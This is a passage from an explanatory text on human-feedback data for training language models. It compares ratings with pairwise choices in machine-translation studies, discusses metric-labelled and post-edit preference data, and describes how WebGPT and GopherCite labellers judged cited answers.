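Here $r_i$ is the students' average rating for translation $i$ and $\hat r_i$ is the predicted rating. Predicting 0.6 for a translation that students rated 0.8 on average adds 0.04 to the sum. A second reward model with the same design was trained on the pairwise choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. Its target was the share of students who preferred each translation, so a seven-to-three vote gave a target of 0.7 for the preferred translation.

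A few hundred judged translations were not enough to train either network, so about 80% of the training examples came from a separate set of 90,000 translations of general text. The researchers had scored these automatically with BLEU.

They tested both reward models on 1,314 new translations, comparing the models' scores with the translation edit rate. This rate is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, divided by the reference's length. Better translations need fewer edits, so a good reward model's scores should have a strong negative correlation with the rate. The correlations were weak, at −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on choices. Dropping inconsistent students made little difference to either.

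Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that ratings are more useful than comparisons for estimating translation quality. But they found the same gap when they replaced the students with automatic BLEU scores (−0.26 for regression and −0.13 for Bradley-Terry), so more reliable human judgment can't explain the gap.

The test also favoured regression because it ranked translations of different sentences against each other. Bradley-Terry scores are only comparable between translations of the same sentence, so a reward model could order every such pair correctly and still do badly.

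The automatically scored examples may have hurt the pairwise model too. For two translations with BLEU scores of 0.6 and 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1), its target was 55%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If 80% of students preferred one translation, the target corresponded to a gap of 1.4. The pairwise model had to fit both scales at once, while the regression model was trained only on values between 0 and 1.

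Finally, the researchers used each reward model to train a translation policy by reinforcement learning. The policy had already learned from 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text and scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 28.1 with the reward model based on ratings and to 27.8 with the one based on choices.

A gain of 1.1 points is a good result for judgments of 800 translations, although Kreutzer and colleagues did not separate the effect of the students' judgments from that of the 90,000 BLEU-scored examples. For comparison, fine-tuning on 153,000 sentence pairs from TED talks gained up to 7 points. The study did not ask people whether they preferred the new translations.

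These results give little evidence that unreliable judgments were limiting training. The policy scored 28.1 with the students' ratings and 28.2 with BLEU scores in their place. Dropping the inconsistent students left the score at 28.1.

### How strong is the case for ratings?

In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues called the reliability of the two formats "comparable", which fits the data better than later, less cautious accounts. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, cited the filtered figures, 0.51 and 0.39, as evidence that comparisons are not easier to judge in translation. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) summarises the study as finding ratings more reliable.

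The 2020 paper also objects to "blanket statements" in favour of comparisons and names the OpenAI papers as examples, arguing that nobody had evaluated the reliability of their data. This criticism is only partly fair. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both measured agreement, but neither team published a controlled test of comparisons against ratings. Comparisons are still popular partly because they are assumed to be easier for people, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) acknowledges.

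In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They chose this format for the same reason as the later OpenAI teams. To test how the format affected learning, they replaced the human judges with a program that had access to every clip's true score. Comparisons worked much better than scores for the robots, whose scores varied widely in size. For the Atari games, where the team had reduced the scores to little more than plus or minus, neither format was consistently better. In Heidelberg, where the automatic scores all lay between 0 and 1, regression on scores worked better. The best format for a reward model therefore seems to depend partly on how regular the scores are, independently of how well people judge.

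The Heidelberg and OpenAI results are even harder to compare because the two teams chose pairs differently. Ziegler and colleagues took candidates from a single policy, so many were very similar. Kreutzer and colleagues picked pairs with a large difference in measured quality, which should have made it easier to choose between them.

The students' alpha for choices was 0.24, while chance-corrected agreement within the research teams of both OpenAI projects was nearly 0.5. Part of the difference is that Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which someone had expressed no preference. The OpenAI researchers were probably also better prepared, since they had discussed their standards at length and the students had two sentences of instructions.

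Even the two Heidelberg alphas, for ratings and for pairwise preferences, measure different things. Students can agree on ratings by giving low marks to translations of sentences that are hard to translate, but this agreement doesn't help a policy choose between two translations of the same sentence. Pairwise agreement can come only from differences between the two translations.

### Later tests of the two formats

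The organisers of the annual WMT translation evaluations switched from five-point scales to rankings in 2007 to improve agreement among judges, then to scores between 0 and 100 in 2016. In 2021 they moved to a scheme in which judges mark each error and its severity.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared that scheme with two side-by-side formats. The same three professional translators judged each translation in all three formats. When they marked errors in one translation at a time, alpha was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. When they chose between two translations, it was 0.24 for both language pairs. Alpha was highest when they marked errors with both translations in view, at 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German.

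One reason is that a judge who sees translations separately may mark an error in one and overlook the same error in the other. In the Chinese data, judges marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 67% when they saw them together. Plain choices cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. Unlike the pairs in Heidelberg, these pairs came from systems of similar quality. However, the single-translation judgments were a year older than the rest, so the format was not the only difference.

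Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate answers from a small language model on a 7-point scale and, separately, choose between the same answers in pairs. The ratings implied the same winner, or the same tie, as the direct choice in only 41% of 500 pairs. Most disagreements involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other (45% of pairs). The two formats produced opposite winners in just 14%.

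Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people making choices, giving half a point when only one of the two judgments was a tie, and got 63%. The same scoring also gives 63% agreement between ratings and choices (41 plus half of 45). So switching between ratings and choices changed the verdict about as often as asking a different person did.

The format mattered more when they evaluated trained models. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate against a fixed model by 11 points, and the rating-trained one raised it by 5. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who evaluates in the same format as the training data may therefore overestimate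 the benefit of that format.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* has the most closely matched ratings and choices, because the same labellers rated both answers and then chose between them. Even when two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, labellers showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. On a benchmark that tests whether reward models give the better of two answers a higher score, models with 70 billion parameters scored 93.0% when trained on the ratings and 92.7% when trained on the choices.

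The choices did that well only when training gave more weight to strong preferences than to slight ones. When every choice counted equally, the score was 91.5%. Training on the ratings and then on the weighted choices gave 93.7%, so each format contained information the other lacked. The advantage ratings had in Heidelberg almost disappeared with a much larger model and about 7,000 pairs.

Collecting both ratings and comparisons need not add much work, because a large part of the work is reading the input. Wu and colleagues asked for 1–7 ratings whenever their labellers compared book summaries, and had them compare up to three pairs per passage to spread the reading time over more comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons to find the best items on a small budget. Most developers still train on comparisons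 and keep any ratings as supplementary information, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

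## Translation preferences from linguists, metrics and post-edits

Comparing two translations takes more skill than comparing two summaries of a Reddit post, which anyone who reads English can do. Annotators have to read the source, notice lost shades of meaning and know what sounds natural in the other language. The Heidelberg students were fluent in both languages, but fluency may not be enough. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), by Freitag, Foster and colleagues, found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked the same translation systems in very different orders. If the professionals are right, training on crowdworkers' choices could make a model worse, and collecting more of those choices wouldn't help.

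Developers also need new labellers for each language pair, because an expert in Korean can't necessarily judge Dutch. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF*, argue that this greatly raises the cost, and that finding enough qualified people may be impractical for languages with little digital text. Much of the work on translation preferences has therefore turned to metric scores, published human translations, and translators' corrections to machine output as substitutes.

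### Ten hours of a linguist's time

Agrawal and colleagues began their dataset, MT-Pref, with a small set of expert ratings. Five systems each translated the same 200 sentences from English into German and 200 from Chinese into English. The systems were Google Translate, GPT-4 and three open models built for translation (two sizes of TowerInstruct, and ALMA-13B-R). One linguist per language pair read all five translations of a sentence together and rated each on a continuous scale, from no meaning preserved to perfect meaning and grammar. Ties were allowed. The linguists were native speakers of German and Chinese, earned $20 an hour and took 10 to 11 hours each.

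That works out at about three minutes per source sentence and 21 cents per rating. Five translations form ten pairs, so each linguist's ratings give 2,000 comparisons. About 10% of the German pairs and 25% of the Chinese pairs were ties, which leaves roughly 1,800 and 1,500 usable preferences at 12 to 14 cents each.

MT-Pref eventually covered 18 translation directions with about 1,000 sources in each. At the linguists' pace, rating five translations of every source would take:

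$$18 \times \frac{1{,}000}{200} \times 10.5 \text{ hours} \approx 950 \text{ hours}$$

At $20 an hour, this would cost about $19,000, a small fraction of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller commercial contract, though Agrawal and colleagues call large-scale collection costly. The estimate leaves out recruitment, training and checking. It also assumes one rating per translation, which would leave no way to measure agreement between linguists. Adding a second linguist for every direction would double the cost. Finding qualified people for all 18 directions may be harder than paying them.

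In the German ratings, the five systems averaged 83 to 88 out of 100, with no significant differences between them. For Chinese to English, Google Translate and GPT-4 averaged 79 to 80 and the open models 66 to 69. The linguist marked up to a quarter of the Chinese source sentences as problematic, so part of this gap may come from differences in how well the systems handled badly written text.

### Metrics as labellers

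Agrawal and colleagues then tested whether quality estimation metrics could replace the linguists. The best overall was the average score from two sizes of XCOMET. Its top-scoring translation was one of the linguist's favourites for 47% of the German sentences and 49% of the Chinese ones. Only COMET, which uses a reference translation, passed 50%, and only for German.

Many sentences had tied favourites, which makes these figures less impressive. Based on the number of top ratings each system received, a random choice would have been right about 26% of the time for German and 39% for Chinese. The metric therefore beat chance by about 20 percentage points for German and 10 for Chinese. Always choosing Google Translate for Chinese would have been right about 57% of the time, more often than any of the metrics.

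Picking the best of five translations is harder than ordering two. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the metric and the linguist put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.27 for German and 0.34 for Chinese. Leaving ties aside, they agreed on roughly two thirds of pairs. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between people, since the professional translators studied by Song and colleagues had an alpha of only about 0.24 when choosing between two translations. Each language pair had only one linguist, so we can't tell how often a second would have agreed with the first.

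Metrics are much better at comparing whole systems. COMET's average scores put nine of the ten system pairs in the same order as the linguist's, for both German and Chinese. Averaging over 200 sentences cancels out many of the metric's errors, but a training pair is a judgment on one sentence, so any error stays in the data.

All 18,000 examples in MT-Pref were then labelled with the XCOMET average. The source texts were published on the web after July 2022, in English and nine other languages. Up to six systems translated each text, and the highest-scoring translation became the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output. Labels for these extremes should be more reliable than labels for an average pair. However, the linguists had checked the metric in only two of the 18 translation directions, and on strong systems, whereas 46% of the rejected translations in the dataset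 came from one weaker system, the multilingual model NLLB.

### Contrastive preference optimisation

Several training methods improved the models' scores, and Agrawal and colleagues got their best overall results with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). Xu and colleagues had designed this method for translation. Its loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w|x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l|x)\big) - \log \pi(y_w|x)$$

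The first part is the DPO loss without the starting model $\pi_0$, so the developer doesn't have to store and run a second model during training. Xu and colleagues justify leaving out $\pi_0$ by proving that this part is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the DPO loss for an ideal $\pi_0$ that gives the preferred translation a probability of 1. But such a model would give the rejected translation a probability of 0, which makes the constant infinite, so the loss is better justified by its experimental results.

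The second part is the SFT term, which stops the preferred translation from becoming less likely. In the earlier example, the DPO loss improved by 0.22 although the log-probability of the preferred translation fell by 2. If the two translations were equally likely at the start, the first part of the CPO loss also improves by 0.22, but the SFT term gets worse by 2, so training would not favour the change.

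Agrawal and colleagues saw this failure when they used DPO without an SFT stage or an SFT term. Both translations became less likely, and for translation out of English, a character-based measure of overlap with the references fell from 52.3 to 49.9. The model still learned to rank translations, and was as good as the CPO model at giving the linguists' best translation a higher probability than their worst.

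Xu and colleagues used about 2,000 sentences for each of five languages paired with English, in both directions. Each sentence had three candidate translations: the reference, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA, the model they wanted to improve. They used two metrics, XCOMET and KIWI-XXL, to pick the best and worst. For translation out of English, CPO raised ALMA's KIWI-XXL score from 82.7 to 85.7, while DPO lowered it to 82.1 and SFT on the preferred translations lowered it to 82.4. Adding the SFT term to ordinary DPO also clearly improved results, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining preference training with SFT.

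The rejected translations have to be good as well. When Xu and colleagues instead made them by randomly deleting and swapping words in the preferred translations, the score reached only 83.1. A strong model rarely makes such errors, so it learns little from being trained to avoid them. It learns more from the subtle mistakes of other strong systems, which are also the hardest for a metric or a person to judge.

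### The human-labelled pairs

Xu and colleagues did collect some human preferences. Labellers compared Google Translate and GPT-4 translations of English sentences from Wikipedia, with 1,056 pairs in German and 1,056 in Chinese. (These counts are from the appendix. The main text gives the size of the set as 1,000.) The labellers judged 23% of the pairs to be ties. The team removed these and added the remaining 1,600 or so to the 20,000 pairs labelled by metrics.

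The extra data made almost no difference. The KIWI-XXL score rose from 84.1 to 84.3 for Chinese and fell from 84.6 to 84.3 for German. Xu and colleagues suggest that there were too many ties and that the labellers may have been biased, since they sometimes chose Google's translation when the researchers thought GPT-4's was better.

The result is weak evidence against human labels. Less than 8% of the training pairs had them, and the researchers measured their effect with the same metrics they had used to label the rest. If the labellers cared about something the metrics miss, a model that learned it would score no higher on those metrics and might score lower. In a fair test, qualified people would compare translations from a model trained with the human labels and a model trained without them.

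### Better translations or better scores?

The gains from MT-Pref have the same problem. Training the 7-billion-parameter TowerInstruct on it with CPO raised COMET scores from 84.3 to 85.1 for translation out of English, and from 82.8 to 83.1 for translation into English. This nearly matched the 13-billion-parameter version without that training, which scored 85.2 and 83.2. The gains into English levelled off at about 400 sources per direction, while those out of English were still growing at 1,000.

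COMET and XCOMET belong to the same family of metrics, so they may miss the same errors. The trained model also improved on Google's MetricX, which was built separately. The only evidence based on the linguists' ratings is that the trained model gave their best translation a higher probability than their worst for 59.5% of sentences, up from 53%. This is a modest gain in ranking translations, and it doesn't show that the model writes better ones. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that only human evaluation can confirm whether people prefer the new translations.

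Xu and colleagues ran a human evaluation on 400 sentences translated from Chinese to English. Four bilingual labellers each rated ALMA's translations of 100 sentences from before and after CPO. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6. The labellers rated the new translation higher for about 150 sentences and the old one higher for about 89, and the rest were ties. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so training on metric labels improved ALMA's translations in this direction.

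However, the metrics seem to overstate how good the trained model is. By their scores, it matched or beat GPT-4, but the linguist who later rated both models for MT-Pref gave it an average of 66 for Chinese to English, the lowest of the five systems, and GPT-4 an average of 79. For German, XCOMET ranked the model second of five, while the linguist ranked it fourth. XCOMET and the linguist disagreed on the order of three pairs of systems, and in two of them XCOMET placed this model too high. The differences in German were small enough to be chance, but this is the pattern to expect when a model has learned to score well on a metric.

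Xu and colleagues had checked for this problem by building the training data with one metric at a time. Scores rose on both metrics whichever one they used, though each model did slightly better on the metric that had labelled its data. Scores also rose by about one point on BLEURT, a metric from outside the family. These checks make it unlikely that the gains were entirely false, but they can't detect a weakness that all the metrics share. The team also argues that CPO's gains must be real because DPO and SFT failed to raise the scores, which they take to show that metric scores are hard to raise. This doesn't follow, because CPO may just be better at raising scores, whether or not the scores reflect quality.

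Training on preference data may also make translations longer. When Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct on Xu and colleagues' dataset, its translations became significantly longer. GPT-4 had written 45% of the preferred translations in that dataset, and the preferred translations were longer on average than the rejected ones. Training on MT-Pref, where the preferred translations came from a wider mix of systems, gave similar scores on the neural metrics but more overlap with the references. The model may have learned GPT-4's style along with its quality, and it's unclear whether readers like that style.

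Even a metric with no systematic bias would overstate progress if developers used it to choose the training data. In the German ratings, XCOMET's correlation with the linguist was 0.34. If the relationship is roughly linear, a translation that scores one standard deviation higher on the metric is, on average, only about a third of a standard deviation better on the linguist's ratings. The rest of the gain is error that happened to favour that translation, and training on many such choices can reinforce errors that recur.

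### Books as ready-made winners

Xu, Zhao and colleagues at Fudan University in China used neither labellers nor metrics in their main experiment, and instead assumed that a skilled human translation is better than their own model's output. They matched about 60,000 paragraphs from the English and Chinese editions of professionally translated books, and added 30,000 sentence pairs from a collection of academic texts and novels. They used a third of this data for SFT. For the rest, their model produced its own translations, and they trained a reward model to score the human versions higher.

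The reward model then guided reinforcement learning. In one translation direction between English and Chinese, people preferred the new model's outputs to the SFT model's by 56% to 26% on one test set, and by 38% to 32% on another. With GPT-4 as the judge, the margin was narrower on the first test set, at 50% to 42%, and much wider on the second, at 62% to 34%. GPT-4 also judged fewer pairs to be ties than people did.

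The reward model is trained only to tell human text from machine text, but the method depends on it learning what makes a translation good. Those tasks overlap, but a reward model could also pick out human text by habits of book translators that don't affect quality. The Fudan team found that the underlying language model matters a great deal. Their main experiments used a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with extensive extra training on Chinese. When they repeated the English-to-Chinese experiment with the original LLaMA 2, people preferred the SFT model to the one trained with reinforcement learning. The weaker model's translations should have been easier to tell from human ones, so the reward model had probably learned differences that had little to do with quality.

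The assumption that the human translation is better also fails for some kinds of text. The team tried the same approach on United Nations documents, whose language is plainer and more repetitive than in books. According to a quality estimation metric, the human translation was better than the SFT model's for only 50% of French sentences and 54% of Spanish ones. Xu and colleagues had found something similar with carefully prepared reference translations, where their two metrics scored GPT-4's translations into English higher than the references 79% and 54% of the time. The gap between those figures is a reason not to take either literally, but the reference in their Haitian election example was less complete than GPT-4's version.

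For the United Nations data, the Fudan team replaced the assumption with labels from the metric. The result for French is a clear warning about training on metric scores:

| English to French, test sentences from WMT | Trained model preferred | SFT model preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation metric | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 51% | 6% |

For French, the trained model improved according to the kind of metric that labelled its data, but got worse according to GPT-4. A second test set showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the metric would have counted French as a success. For Arabic, where the human and machine translations differed more in quality, both the metric and GPT-4 favoured the trained model. No people judged either language, and GPT-4 isn't a reliable substitute, because its margins differed widely from people's in the Chinese experiments.

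### Post-edits

Translation companies often have people correct machine translations before publication. The corrected version can then serve as the preferred output and the raw translation as the rejected one. The editor has already judged the translation, and the two versions usually differ only where the editor saw a problem. The errors in the raw translation are therefore close to the subtle mistakes that CPO needs in rejected outputs.

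*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* tested this idea on 7,000 English–German pairs and 9,290 English–Russian pairs. Models usually learn from post-edits through SFT, which discards the raw translation. Because the two versions share most of their words, SFT on the post-edit also makes the original mistake more likely. Before training, the model gave the German post-edit a higher probability than the raw translation in 58% of test pairs. SFT raised this to 62%, and SFT followed by a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two versions raised it to 70%.

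Adding preference training after SFT raised the score on the larger version of XCOMET from 97.0 to at most 97.6 for German, and from 93.6 to at most 94.8 for Russian. The researchers had used the smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training, so XCOMET was not an independent measure of the improvement. The combined training also scored better on MetricX, but nobody asked translators to compare the results.

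Post-edits are also an imperfect source of preferences. Editors left 57% of the Russian translations unchanged, compared with 6% of the German ones. An unchanged translation is both the preferred and the rejected text, so its two probabilities are always equal and the preference term of the loss provides no training signal. The model can still learn from the approved translation, but only through the SFT term. A busy editor may also leave a clumsy sentence unchanged, or change a good one to follow a client's house style.

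Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, used 800 post-edited pairs, 100 for each of eight languages. The English–German pair they print as an example is identical on both sides. They assume that some pairs carry a clearer preference than others, and add a term to the loss that is meant to reflect this:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{CAPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} + \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi(y_w|x)}{\log \pi(y_l|x)}\right)$$

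The added ratio is supposed to grow when the model already prefers the post-edit, but as printed it shrinks, because log-probabilities are negative. With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a log-probability of −10 for the post-edit and −20 for the raw translation makes the expression in brackets 1 + 1 = 2 and the loss 0.13. If the two values are swapped, so that the model prefers the raw translation, the expression is −1 + 4 = 3 and the loss falls to 0.05. The ordinary term outweighs the ratio only when the log-probabilities are below about −20, which is more common for long texts.

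Pokharel and colleagues report that their model ranked held-out post-edits above raw translations 16% more often on average than a DPO model did. They then tested it on chat, summaries and instruction following, so their experiments don't show whether post-edits made it better at translation.

### When the corrections go out of date

A post-edit only has to be better than the translation it corrects. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Amazon, where the available post-edits corrected older translation systems. The much stronger model that replaced them often produces translations that are better overall than the post-edits. Collecting new post-edits for every model would be too expensive for a service that handles millions of text segments a month.

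The new model was GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters. The team had 24,000 English–Hindi post-edits, selected because they made the style more conversational or tidied the punctuation. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged each translation on seven points, including accuracy, fluency and the company's style guide. DPO on the old post-edits lowered the share of translations that passed all seven by 0.4 percentage points, which is well within the noise. SFT raised it by 1.8 points.

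Their own method treats the old corrections as evidence of what to avoid. It has three parts:

- It lowers the probability of both old translations, and lowers that of the raw one more.
- It adds a penalty if the model becomes less likely to produce the translation it would have written before training.
- It limits how far the model's predictions can move at each token, so that a change in one phrase disturbs the rest as little as possible.

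None of these parts helped much alone. The first two together raised the pass rate by 7.4 points, and all three raised it by 14.9. On 10,000 unselected English–Turkish post-edits, the full method gained 4.6 points. Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points, close to the language model's figure. They also found that accuracy fell by 3.5 points, mostly because the model left some phrases untranslated.

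The usual metrics would have led the team to choose the wrong model. With the old post-edits as references, SFT raised BLEU from 37.4 to 45.8, but few more translations passed every check. The model that translators preferred scored below the untrained model on both BLEU and COMET. Under the style guide, translations were supposed to use everyday words borrowed from English, while the old post-edits used more formal Hindi, so following the guide lowered the scores. The Fudan experiment had the opposite problem, since training on a metric's choices raised scores but another judge did not find the translations better.

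Dhaipule and colleagues note that imitation works better than their method when the post-edits are better than the new model's output in every respect. Their method also can't help when the new model's output is already better than the post-edits in every respect. To find out which case applies, a developer needs fresh judgments of the new model's translations from people who know both languages, though a sample may be enough.

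## Answers with cited sources: WebGPT and GopherCite

Labellers can check summaries against the original post and translations against the source text, but they have nothing to check answers to questions against and may not know the subject. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked DeepMind's language model Gopher who had died doing the luge at the Olympics. Gopher described an accident that never happened, in which a South Korean athlete lost control of his sled at about 60 mph during the 2018 Games and died on impact. A labeller who didn't know the story was false might prefer the answer for its detail, and a reward model trained on such choices would learn to favour invented detail.

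In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, copy out passages and write a paragraph-length answer that cites them. Labellers then judged how well the passages supported the answer, because the team thought that having them look the facts up themselves would be too difficult and subjective. Menick and colleagues took a similar approach a few months later with GopherCite.

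### Browsing by text command

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so the OpenAI team wrote a program that converted web pages to plain text. At each step, the program gave the model the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions. The model then issued a command, for example to search Bing, follow a link, scroll down or quote a passage. The program saved each quotation with the page title and site name. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved quotations, then wrote the answer.

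Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The program blocked Reddit so that the model couldn't copy answers from it. To teach GPT-3 the commands, labellers answered questions using a graphical version of the same browser. The team collected 6,209 of these demonstrations for SFT.

### The labelling task

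For each comparison, the labeller saw a question and two answers, each with its own quotations. The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered. The labeller skips the rest of the task for flagged questions.
2. Read the first answer and its quotations.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of each source that the answer relies on.
4. Mark how well supported each claim in the answer is, and how relevant it is to the question. A claim counts as supported if a reliable source backs it up or if it is common knowledge.
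5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers for unsupported and irrelevant information, for the usefulness of what they say at each level of support, and for coherence.
7. Choose the more useful answer overall, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

Labellers were instructed to base their final choice first on whether an answer contained unsupported information, and second on whether it addressed the core question. By contrast, labellers of Reddit summaries had been told to put capturing the essence of a post above accuracy.

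For most of the project, the team required all seven steps in only 10% of comparisons. In the other 90%, labellers could go straight to the final choice, and the paper doesn't report how often they did. Training used only the final choice, with "much better" and "better" merged. The team tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The intermediate steps may still have led labellers to choose more carefully.

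### Time, people and agreement

The team collected 21,548 comparisons and used about 16,000 to train the reward models and the rest for evaluation. The public release contains 19,578, with the quotations, both answers and the strength of the preference. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, which comes to about 3,600 hours in total. The demonstrations took 15 minutes each, or about 1,550 hours. In the later OpenAI project, comparing two summaries of a book passage took an average of 2.3 minutes.

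Ten freelancers from Upwork provided about a quarter of the data, and 46 people from the labelling company Surge AI provided the rest. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. The team paid them by the hour and checked their work by hand during a paid trial. The five most active labellers produced around half of the data, so the reward model learned largely from the judgments of a few people.

The researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every labeller do the same ones. Labellers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. A comparison counted as half an agreement when only one of the two people had called the answers equally good. These rates are close to the agreement on Reddit summaries, even though answers are harder to check, and higher than the 63% that Bansal and colleagues found for general answers without quotations.

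Nakano and colleagues argue that references make labels less noisy, because it is easier to define a procedure for checking whether an answer is supported than whether it is true. The agreement rates are consistent with this but do not establish it, because the team published no rate for the same kind of answers without references, and Bansal and colleagues used different questions and labellers.

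### Choosing the best of 64

Nakano and colleagues used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n selection, in which the language model answers the same question n times and the reward model picks the highest-scoring answer. Selection needs no further training, but it multiplies the computation needed to answer a question by n.

Selecting the best of 64 answers from the largest SFT model worked better than reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the SFT model 68% of the time, while they preferred the reinforcement learning model's answer to that same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was little better than selection alone.

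One advantage of selection is that the 64 attempts can visit different websites, and the reward model compares what they found after the fact. Selection also stays closer to the starting model. The KL divergence from choosing the best of n is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 3.2 for $n = 64$. The team stopped reinforcement learning at a divergence of about 12. The reward model's training data came mainly from SFT models and best-of-n selection, so its scores were probably less reliable for the answers that reinforcement learning produced.

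More comparisons would probably have helped. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the Reddit summaries. Doubling the model's size added only about 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 for summaries. But doubling the training set again would have taken around 2,700 hours of labelling.

### Against demonstrators and Reddit users

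Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. Both kinds of answer were written using the same browser and cited sources in the same style. We would not normally expect a model that only imitates the demonstrators to beat them, so the gain probably came from the comparisons. The demonstrators were also paid and had detailed instructions, unlike the Reddit users whose summaries the 2020 models imitated. However, the same procedure produced both these judgments and the reward model's training data, so the model had an advantage in matching what these labellers liked.

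In a second test, the team compared the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They removed the model's citations, since Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new labellers with much shorter instructions. These labellers preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues give this figure less weight than the 56%. Many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies, and the people who ask them want an original explanation in simple terms, which the model had not learned to provide.

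The team also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a dataset of short questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The model beat GPT-3 on both measures but fell short of human performance.

Some of WebGPT's errors came from bad sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and cited an unreliable site. GPT-3, prompted to be helpful, declined to comment on this question, as it did on 49% of the dataset. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the preference for reliable sources carried over poorly because the training questions were not designed to trick the model.

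### GopherCite's two labels

GopherCite sends the question itself to Google instead of choosing its own searches. It then reads the results and writes a short claim followed by one quotation. The software can restrict the quotation to words that appear in the page, so the model can't make one up. For the luge question, GopherCite named the Georgian athlete Nodar Kumaritashvili and quoted a news report of his death in training for the 2010 Games.

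Labellers gave each answer two yes-or-no labels before choosing the one they preferred:

- *Plausible* means that the answer would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. It must be coherent and on topic.
- *Supported* means that the quotation is enough to convince the labeller that the whole answer is true. An answer fails if the labeller needs more information or happens to know that it is false.

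An answer can be plausible or supported without being both. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page containing that claim. The labellers marked this as supported but not plausible. GopherCite also gave Castleford as the town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team. That answer is plausible but not supported, because the quotation mentioned only the team.

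If only one answer had both labels, labellers were told to prefer it. Otherwise they could choose freely, giving some weight to helpfulness, natural English and less text to read. They were not allowed to look anything up, and when judging Wikipedia quotations, they were told to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. This made the task simpler than WebGPT's, where labellers had to rate the sources.

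The labellers lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers had 100 candidates judge 20 comparisons and kept the 24 who, excluding ties, agreed with them at least 85% of the time on each of the two labels and on the preference. Further rounds brought the pool to 113 people. The 85% threshold was an entry requirement and is weak evidence of how often the labellers agreed on later work. With 20 comparisons, someone whose long-run agreement with the researchers is 80% has about a 41% chance of reaching 85% on any given one of the three judgments.

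The reward model learned from 33,242 comparisons:

| Source | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions (questions with short answers in Wikipedia) | 17,954 |
| FEVER (fact-checking claims) | 5,817 |
| ELI5 | 5,338 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 3,856 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 277 |

The team generated the FEVER comparisons automatically, so labellers judged only the remaining 27,400 or so. FEVER contains claims people had marked as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. The team turned a claim into a question such as "Is it true that...?" and paired a "yes" with a "no", using the same quotation for both. In other pairs, the answers were the same but one had random sentences as its quotation, so the reward model had to use the quotation to tell them apart. The researchers judged 50 of these comparisons themselves and agreed with 87% of the automatic preferences.

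Menick and colleagues also avoided the cost of human-written demonstrations. They prompted Gopher with a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers. For SFT, they used about 5,000 of these that labellers had marked as both plausible and supported.

### Results and declining to answer

The researchers tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5. The table gives the percentage of answers that labellers marked as both plausible and supported.

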